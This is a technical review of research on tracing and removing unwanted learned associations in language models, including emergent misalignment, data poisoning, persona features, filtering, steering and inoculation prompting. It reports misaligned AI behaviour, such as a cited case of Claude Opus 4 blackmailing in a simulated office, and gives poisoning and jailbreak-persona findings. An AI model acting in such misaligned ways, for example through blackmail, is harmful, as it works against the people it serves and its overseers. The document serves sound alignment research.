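| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

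Averaged over all their settings, the two fixes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

They also tested the log-odds fix on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how far factual accuracy fell. For TRAK, the drop grew from 8% to 40%. For EK-FAC with both fixes, it grew from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens mattered much less here, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction.

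The retraining result is important because the log-odds score departs from the influence formula. The model was trained with cross-entropy, so an estimate of what each token did at the end of training should include the factor 1 − p. All of these tests also use one-token answers. A habit such as giving reckless advice may depend on a whole response, in which case keeping ten tokens could discard most of the evidence. A real investigation also has no known sources to help choose how many tokens to keep.

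### Doubts about influence functions

Some researchers doubt that influence functions suit language models at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. They then traced the model's harmful answers with two influence methods, DataInf and LiSSA, and by comparing activations:

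| Harmful and harmless examples | Top result harmful, DataInf | Top result harmful, LiSSA | Top result harmful, activations | Share of harmful examples found, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 and 60 | 52.5% | 40.8% | 97.5% | 49.7% |
| 20 and 230 | 7.3% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 51.3% |

The influence methods failed as harmful data became rarer. Comparing activations nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but its top 20 results missed about half of the harmful examples in the larger datasets. For Mistral-7B with 230 harmless examples, they missed 84%.

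Li and colleagues blame the approximations, uncertainty about when fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself. They prove that when the Hessian has low rank, damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence formula does little more than compare gradients. They object to the definition because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, although only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests.

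The argument about distance is the weakest. An influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so it accounts for direction, and two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The strength of the argument about approximations depends on the method. Sindlinger's team found that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did better than plain gradient similarity on all four grammatical constructions. They also cite *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) as finding that methods in this family have lower approximation error than methods that leave out the Hessian.

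The test in the table also relies on the assumption that harmful examples are the influential ones, which favours methods that recognise harmful text. Jiao and colleagues made recognition harder by adding toxic requests paired with safe refusals, which resemble the unsafe examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for comparing activations in the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.989 to 0.585, and the score for LESS, the compressed-gradient method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The WildGuard classifier's score hardly changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. No method was best on all the benchmark's tasks, which also include choosing training data and tracing facts.

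Different methods may rank the data differently because they measure different kinds of influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the Singapore group that raised the doubts, now give this explanation in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute each kind of influence exactly. Removing an example and increasing its weight gave different rankings, and the ranking from a single training step was almost unrelated to the one from reoptimising the whole model. An investigator who plans to delete a thousand examples should therefore not expect the best ranking to be the one that most accurately predicts the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight.

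Training data attribution methods often disagree with each other. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They grouped the methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from another model, or shared words. Methods in the same group often agreed on which of two examples matters more, but methods from different groups mostly did not. They advise anyone who wants a low-compute substitute for a method to choose one from the same group.

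Even that advice needs care. Schoenegger and Roth tested agreement by fitting a separate model for each test prompt to predict one method's choices from another's scores. The fitted weight can be negative, so one method's choices also count as predictable from the other's scores when the two rank the examples in opposite orders. This may be why gradient methods with and without the Hessian looked interchangeable on this measure although their rankings had almost no average correlation. The study does not retrain any models without the selected data, so it can't show which method is right. Two gradient methods may also agree because they share the same errors.

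### Designing the retraining test

Suppose an investigator suspects that 300 of 6,000 fine-tuning examples cause an unwanted link between two concepts. Retraining without them tests whether they are necessary for the link, and adding them to a dataset that doesn't produce the link tests whether they are sufficient. Both tests are needed because training data can be redundant. If the record responsible appears twice, removing one copy leaves most of the link. When the link survives removal but adding the examples produces it, other data probably have the same effect, and the investigator should look for them. When removal eliminates the link but adding the examples doesn't produce it, they probably work only in combination with others.

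Each test needs a control, because any change to the data changes the model. The basic control is a random set of the same size. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces how models learn grammar from sentences that do not contain the construction in question. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the paper found that removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. The random set should also match the suspected examples in total length and topic. Otherwise, a model might give bad medical advice less often simply because it saw less medical text. A set chosen by BM25 text search is a useful second control, since it shows whether the influence scores found anything that the search would have missed.

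Altering the examples avoids some of these problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) studies what makes a model decline to answer, using 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. It selects 1,600 examples and compares four ways of treating them, keeping the data in the same order: deleting them, doubling their weight, replacing their responses with refusals, and replacing their responses with compliant answers. Because the selection is fixed, the comparison separates the question of which examples matter from the question of what about them matters. For bad career advice, an investigator could keep each question and replace only the answer with good advice, which leaves the topics and the size of the dataset unchanged.

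The prompts used to test the retrained model should differ from those that produced the ranking. A ranking built on 44 questions partly reflects the peculiarities of those questions, so removing the top examples may change the model's answers to them more than it changes the habit in general. The final test should also measure the behaviour itself, and training should continue long enough to show whether deletion only delayed the behaviour, as it did with attention heads.

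### How many runs are enough

Retraining is noisy, and many of the differences that matter are small. Suppose 45% of answers are misaligned after training on all the data and 40% after removing the suspects, with 440 answers from each model. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/440 + 0.40 × 0.60/440) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A five-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors, so one model of each kind can't establish it. With 12 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 3.3/√12, or about 1 point, and the drop looks very clear.

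But the 440 answers from one run are not independent, because they all come from the same trained model, which may be unusually misaligned by chance. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference is about 7.8 points with one run of each kind and about 2.3 points with 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop at the 5% significance level, the investigator would need about 19 runs of each kind. Sampling unlimited answers from every model would only reduce that to about 16, so beyond a few hundred answers per model, compute is better used for more runs.

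The simplest correct analysis calculates one rate per run and compares the runs. Where possible, each run with the suspected data removed should be paired with a comparison run that has the same initial parameters and a similar data order, because the difference within a pair may vary less than the rates themselves. An investigator who wants to draw conclusions about questions in general will also learn more from asking ten different questions once each than from asking the same question ten times.

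Random controls need several runs as well. In the DATE-LM benchmark, three random selections of fine-tuning data gave scores of 59.4%, 60.2% and 60.9% on a general-knowledge test. Three of the five selection methods differed from the random average by less than this 1.5-point spread.

### Tracing persona features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues investigated where the persona features they had found by steering come from, without retraining a model from scratch. Steering in reverse gave further evidence that these features affect misaligned behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, subtracting the feature for a harmful jailbreak persona lowered misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after training on bad medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after bad legal advice. Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had suppressed could also reduce misalignment. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature for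 statements about the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical advice.

The companies that made these models do not publish their pretraining data, so the team used one million web pages from the open data for OLMo 3 as a proxy. The pages were spread evenly over 24 topics, and the team ranked them by the average strength of each of 23 features. Many of the top pages were blogs, political opinion pieces and descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. The top pages for the villain and domination features were concentrated in a few topics. Those for the sarcasm and jailbreak features covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone or described ways around restrictions.

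To check whether the pages affect the features, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 pages. The feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases. They then tested whether the pages could cause misalignment. For three features, they filtered the top 50,000 pages, had a language model write a fitting prompt for each, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. One version of the dataset used the human-written pages as responses, with only web clutter removed. For the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page.

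The human-written version did not produce coherent misalignment. Its highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The synthetic version raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.42%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. It also worked across models, as Gemma 2 reached 10.83% when trained on pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature. These rates are well below those seen after training on bad medical advice.

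Synthetic pairs might cause misalignment whatever pages they come from, so the researchers repeated the procedure with random pages. At the same learning rate, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 3.96% with random pages and 10.42% with the selected pages. Gemma 2's rates were 3.75% and 6.25%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The content therefore seems to matter as well as the format. However, each rate comes from 240 answers by a single trained model. Gemma 3's difference of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, but neither this nor the confidence interval accounts for variation between training runs.

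These experiments show what kind of text the features respond to, and that questions and answers based on such text can make a finished model somewhat misaligned. They do not show that the models learned the features from such text. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the selected pages were in the pretraining data, although similar web pages very probably were. Every model in the experiments already had the features before it saw the selected pages, so the synthetic pairs may have strengthened a persona that the model had learned from quite different text.

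The failed test of the human-written pages doesn't rule them out as a cause either. Fine-tuning a chat model on web pages teaches it to answer questions with text that resembles a web page, which makes many answers incoherent whatever the pages contain. Pretraining doesn't cause this problem, because the model has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining may create the persona and that fine-tuning then attaches it to the assistant's role. The synthetic pairs would attach it efficiently because they already have the form of an assistant's answers. But the pairs also differ from the pages in wording, and the team did not test questions and answers written by people.

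A direct test would pretrain one model with the villain and domination pages and another with matched random pages in their place, then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. If the first model became more misaligned than the second across several runs, the pages would count as a source. The researchers write that filtering or adding pages during pretraining was beyond their computing budget. A small model would need less computing, but it would have to be large enough to become misaligned.

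## Removing the entanglement by changing the data

Once retraining has confirmed that certain examples cause a link, the team can delete them. This option requires the least judgement, because nobody has to work out what the model should have learned from the examples instead. But the model also loses whatever else it would have learned from them, and deletion achieves little if the remaining data produce the same link, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad career advice.

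Relabelling keeps an example but changes what the model learns from it. It suits preference pairs, where swapping the two responses reverses which one the model learns to prefer. In Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment, swapping reduced harmful answers more than deleting the same pairs did. The new label has to be correct, though, because a wrong one trains the model to make the opposite mistake.

Web pages have no labels to swap, so the nearest equivalent for pretraining text is rewriting. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a section of 4chan notorious for racist and obscene posts, removing the toxicity while keeping any useful facts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite unsafe web text so that it explains the risks or why a claim is misleading, producing over 100 billion tokens. *When Should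 We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also uses a version of the most harmful examples that consists of a request followed by a refusal.

Rewriting preserves the most information, but the new text carries the tendencies of the model that wrote it. If that model and the one being trained share a base model, the text may pass on traits that no reader could find in it. Rewriting may also fix only the cases it covers. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) checks for this by rewriting hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and testing separately on hate speech about other targets.

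Down-weighting is a compromise between keeping and deleting a doubtful example. The team multiplies the example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 amounts to deletion. In the earlier model of nine people, counting the odd record half as much lowers the group weight from 0.167 to 0.1, which weakens the link without removing it.

### When to add examples instead

Sometimes A and B become entangled because they always appear together in the data, even though nothing is wrong with any individual example. Suppose a model predicts ratings from skill and group membership, and the data contain eight people. Four have the skill, belong to the group and are rated 1. The other four have neither attribute and are rated 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly, and training that starts with both weights at zero gives each attribute a weight of 0.5.

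Deleting two of the four people with both attributes changes nothing. Deleting all four leaves no evidence that skill matters. But if we add one person who belongs to the group, lacks the skill and has a rating of 0, the only weights that fit the data perfectly are 1 for skill and 0 for group.

In the model of nine people, deletion was the better choice because only one record was odd and the other eight already showed each attribute separately. Adding four people with both attributes and a rating of 1 would lower the group weight to 0.071, not to zero. Deletion therefore suits a few wrong examples, while addition suits many acceptable but one-sided ones. If almost every playful answer in a dataset mentions goblins, deleting those answers would leave the model little to learn playfulness from. The team should instead add playful answers without goblins, and perhaps some dry answers about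 folklore that mention goblins.

A language model has enough parameters to memorise one counterexample as an exception, so it needs many varied ones. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that Google's PaLM models agreed with users about false sums, even though the models could identify the sums as wrong. The researchers used public language tasks to create examples that teach a model not to let the user's opinion affect its answer. A short round of fine-tuning on these examples significantly reduced sycophancy on new prompts. Deleting every conversation in which the assistant agrees with the user would instead have removed many correct answers.

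Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove the entanglement. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that a linear model trained only on the original data can't distinguish a legitimate feature from a spurious one if both predict the label. For preference data, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Moya and colleagues that reliance on spurious traits can persist even with unlimited comparisons.

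Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious trait. If Δ is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives to the two responses, and σ converts it into a probability of preferring the first, a natural loss for a tie is

L_tie = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the model gives both responses the same score (Δ = 0). If the responses differ only in length, the model can reach that minimum only if length doesn't affect its scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates ties by taking two answers to one question and attaching both to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so a model that scores the one with bullet points higher is rewarding the format. *Selective Tie Learning* uses influence functions to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's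 reliance on the unwanted feature, and achieves similar reductions with fewer ties than random selection.

Counterexamples can overcorrect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tunes reward models on examples that teach them to disfavour five traits. Miscalibration against human preferences fell by 22.8% for vagueness, 17.1% for jargon and 3.4% for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the original model already favoured sycophantic responses less than people did. The team should measure the direction of a link before adding data to oppose it.

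### The arithmetic of filtering

A pretraining dataset is too large for people to read, so deleting bad documents from it depends on a classifier. Suppose one million of a billion documents (0.1%) are bad. A classifier with 95% recall removes 950,000 of them and leaves 50,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also removes about 10 million of the 999 million good documents, so more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are good.

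Those 10 million are only 1% of the good documents, but they are the ones that most resemble the bad documents. A filter for text that associates doctors with men would probably also remove articles about sexism in medicine, some of which weaken the association. OpenAI faced the same problem on a small scale with the word "frog".

A second classifier can review everything the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the number of good documents lost falls from 10 million to about 100,000. However, it lets some bad documents back in, so the number of bad documents left in the data rises from 50,000 to 97,500.

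Even the original 50,000 can matter, although they make up only about 0.005% of what remains. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents could implant an association in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A small percentage therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect. Ordinary documents would probably have less effect than these did, because these all contained the same unusual association and the rest of the data didn't contradict it.

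To test how labeling mistakes affect filtering, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, retrained models of up to 521 million parameters, and measured how well the filter still suppressed medical knowledge. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further increases mattered less once it was high. They also found that a stricter threshold, which removes more good text in order to miss less bad text, can work well for a large enough model, although the model then has less text from which to learn everything else and performs somewhat worse outside medicine.

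### Removing a body of knowledge

Several teams have filtered pretraining data to keep models from learning a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but lack knowledge related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist papers. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, a weaker version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

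The filtered models performed at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer to a question about the subject separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Restoring the missing knowledge took more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times as much as it took to undo methods applied after pretraining. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in their prompt.

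O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the specialist papers to include false information, then added the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess answers from superficial clues, and that the scattered errors did not teach them a coherent false belief.

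Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities.

Sometimes only a few sentences in a document are relevant, so Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical SAE features, extended the labels to neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. In one version of token removal, they ignored the loss on medical tokens. In the other, they also hid those tokens from the model.

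Token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30.

### Removing a link instead

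These experiments succeeded at removing a whole subject, which is a different task from breaking an entanglement. If a model doesn't need to know about medicine, any text about it is a candidate for removal. Separating "doctor" from "man" requires keeping both concepts and removing only the association between them. A filter that recognises subjects can't do this, and removing documents that contain both words would discard useful text while leaving indirect connections in place.

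O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A propensity such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and the model can learn it from many kinds of text. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the bad-advice results, where the remaining examples could replace those the researchers deleted.

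In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of deleting and adding training data. They asked whether fiction and news about dangerous AI teach a model that AI assistants behave badly. The model should know what AI and deception are without expecting AIs to be deceptive.

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One used ordinary data. For another, they removed text about AI and negative text about other intelligent non-human characters, which amounted to 9.30% of pretraining documents, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and choose either badly or well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They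 had written synthetic documents for one set of scenarios but not for the other:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The added documents may have helped more partly because they closely matched the test, since both describe an AI choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The effect on the second set of scenarios shows that the model did not simply memorise the answers, but those scenarios have the same format. The study also measures choices between written options, not what a model does when it acts on its own.

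The benefit persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training produced most of the effect, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. The largest average loss across seven capability tests was 4 percentage points.

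Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company blamed science fiction in the training data for Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a simulated office, and responded by teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour. A forum post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, adds that Anthropic now trains on documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations.

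### Penalising influential tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make influence functions useful for reducing toxicity. They started with deletion, training Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, ranking the documents by their influence on toxic completions, and retraining without the top ones. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

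They then changed both the ranking and the treatment. They subtracted the average gradient for harmless completions from the average gradient for toxic ones, which cancels the influence of common words and punctuation. They also scored individual tokens, favoured documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included the token on either side of each one. This gave them a set T with about 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting these, they trained the model to avoid them:

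L = −Σ_{j not in T} log pⱼ + λ Σ_{j in T} log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. The first sum is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls as the tokens in T become less likely. The researchers set λ = 1, which gives each of these tokens a weight of −1. Deletion gives them a weight of 0, so the influence formula predicts that the penalty has twice the effect of deletion.

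The results for Pythia-1B show both the benefit and the cost. The first column of figures gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic:

| Treatment | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
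| Removing documents that a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduces toxicity far more than either filter. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from influence functions, because the filters delete text and IF-Guide penalises it. A fairer control would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier. The classifier did much better than influence functions at choosing text to delete. In Pythia-160M, removing the documents it rated as toxic cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by 46%.

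Fluency declined much less when Coalson and colleagues used the penalty to fine-tune an existing model. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with pretraining.

They describe the trained model as avoiding toxic concepts entirely, but one of their tests suggests that it could still write toxic text and had learned to suppress it. When they steered the model with a toxicity direction computed from its activations, adding the direction had no effect, while subtracting it produced toxic completions for every prompt. The fluency tests used only non-toxic text, so they don't show whether the model can still discuss offensive language when a user has a good reason to ask. A penalty on "goblin" would similarly leave open whether the model can still discuss folklore.

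### When unwanted data is useful

A model may need examples of something to recognise and avoid it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text makes models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity. In one of its experiments, filtering out 9.2% of a large text collection reduced measures of toxic output by an average of 18.1% and measures of recognition by only 1.0%.

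Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic text can even make the finished model less toxic. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a feature direction of length 1. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature with few training examples overlapped heavily with some other feature. The overlap fell as the researchers added examples of the rare feature. If toxicity is similarly rare in filtered web text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so that steering against toxicity damages other abilities.

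They tested the idea on OLMo-1B. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed, varied the share of 4chan posts in the data from 0% to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan data than with none. This is evidence of a clearer representation, but they did not measure Eᵢ in these models, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled is partly an extrapolation from the toy model.

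After pretraining, they applied several methods of reducing toxicity and scored the models' completions from 0 to 100:

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

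Training on 4chan data made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and it also predicted ordinary text better. Of the proportions tested, 10% 4chan data worked best with steering. But these models are small, and no ordinary web dataset contains close to 10% 4chan posts, so the best proportion for a large model could be quite different.

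Later work supports the idea only in part. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. They suggest that the extra documents may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues propose. But other ways of adding such documents led to misalignment that lasted through post-training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

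Whether the benefit replicates might also depend on what kind of text teaches the model about harm. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compares web text with safety-related text at the end of pretraining. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety-related text reduced the later loss of refusals on one test from 51.2 to 35.3 points. Repeating the text to reach 500 million tokens gave nearly the same result, 35.7.

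Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the training data made a model better at recognizing medical questions. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that token filtering worked because medical words were unfamiliar to the model, so it only had to refuse when it saw them. A model trained without toxic posts has still seen most of the words in those posts in harmless contexts, so it has to judge how someone is using them.

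This difference matters for entanglements because both concepts usually remain in the data, and the model has to tell appropriate combinations from inappropriate ones. Removing every example of the combination could make that harder. A team should compare filtered and unfiltered models after all later training, including any steps meant to correct the behaviour. In Tice's experiment, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI was the worst of the base models but ended up better than the ordinary model after later training.

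## Keeping the data and changing how the model learns from it

A team can't always delete or rewrite the examples behind a link. The examples may also teach something the model needs, the link may come from a pattern across the whole dataset, or the team may never find the source. In these cases, the team can keep the data and change the training procedure so that the model learns the wanted behaviour with less of the unwanted one.

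### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes chosen directions from the model's activations while the model trains:

1. Find candidate directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction, and select the directions that represent something unwanted.
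3. Fine-tune on the unchanged data, removing the selected directions from the activations at every step.
4. Run the finished model without the removal.

If the selected directions v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular and have length 1, step 3 replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

For example, removing the component of h = (3, 2) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). The loss no longer depends on the removed component, so its gradient with respect to h has no component along v, and the training step doesn't push the model to strengthen that component.

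Casademunt and colleagues used CAFT to fine-tune two open models on Betley's insecure code. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. When they removed PCA directions, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still wrote insecure code. Models trained without CAFT on fewer insecure examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote insecure code equally often, so CAFT does more than slow down learning.

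Another task involved a correlation like the one between "doctor" and "man". The model had to choose the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the person's profession also predicted the right answer, so filtering could not have helped. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got test sentences with the reverse correlation wrong. Removing SAE features for gender and profession during fine-tuning improved its accuracy. On some tasks with spurious correlations, the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed on a task that required distinguishing questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the team could not find separate features for the two.

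CAFT doesn't require examples of the unwanted behaviour. The team looked only at the training data and at the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts. But someone has to read a lot of text to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions, and the model may still learn the concept through directions that nobody removed.

### Preventative steering

Chen's team, which introduced persona vectors, also proposed adding the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. At one layer, training replaces the activation h with

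h̃ = h + εv

where v is the persona vector and ε is the steering strength. The finished model runs without the added vector.

Suppose the model fits the training data best when its activation's component along the vector for evil is 3, and that component starts at 1. Ordinary training would raise it to 3. If the team adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so training leaves the model's own component at 1, and it is still 1 when the team removes the vector. If the team adds 4, the total is 5, and training lowers the model's own component to −1.

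*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on openly evil answers. Before training, the loss gradient pushed activations towards the evil vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012. Adding the vector at strength 2 made the gradient push away from it (−0.021). Compared with the original model's activations, the steered model's were 7.0 lower along the evil vector after training, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model's were 5.7 higher. Steering reduced the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

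A strength of 9 lowered the score to 2.8, but strong steering also blocks other learning. Grant and colleagues made a version of the data in which every evil answer was in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use capitals 99.4% of the time. Steering at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and higher strengths mostly prevented the model from learning to use capitals. A team that keeps its data to teach the model a useful skill should therefore measure how well the model learns that skill.

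The team has to name the trait in advance and build a vector for it, and even a correct vector can fail. Steering against hallucination, for example, lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. A vector for one trait may also protect against a second trait, even if the second trait's vector doesn't protect against the first. At strength 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on sycophantic data, but the sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4. Grant and colleagues had predicted both results by measuring gradients before any fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than a training run.

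Removing only the gradient's component along the evil vector, without changing the activations, made almost no difference to how evil the model became (89.6, compared with 90.0). Blocking the training signal along one direction is therefore not enough. CAFT may work better because it also hides the direction from the later layers during training.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can replace the vector. Two teams published this idea in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when using the model.

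Tan and colleagues demonstrated inoculation with maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from these answers. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability p of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the factor 1 − p in its gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the example pushes the model towards Spanish only about a tenth as hard. Measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this explanation. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. Preventative steering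 at strength 2 raised the loss to 3.97, so this explanation doesn't cover steering at that strength.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while the models still learned to write such code. It also worked on harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, which otherwise cause some misalignment. The instruction has to describe the trait, since a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the errors in the code gave no protection.

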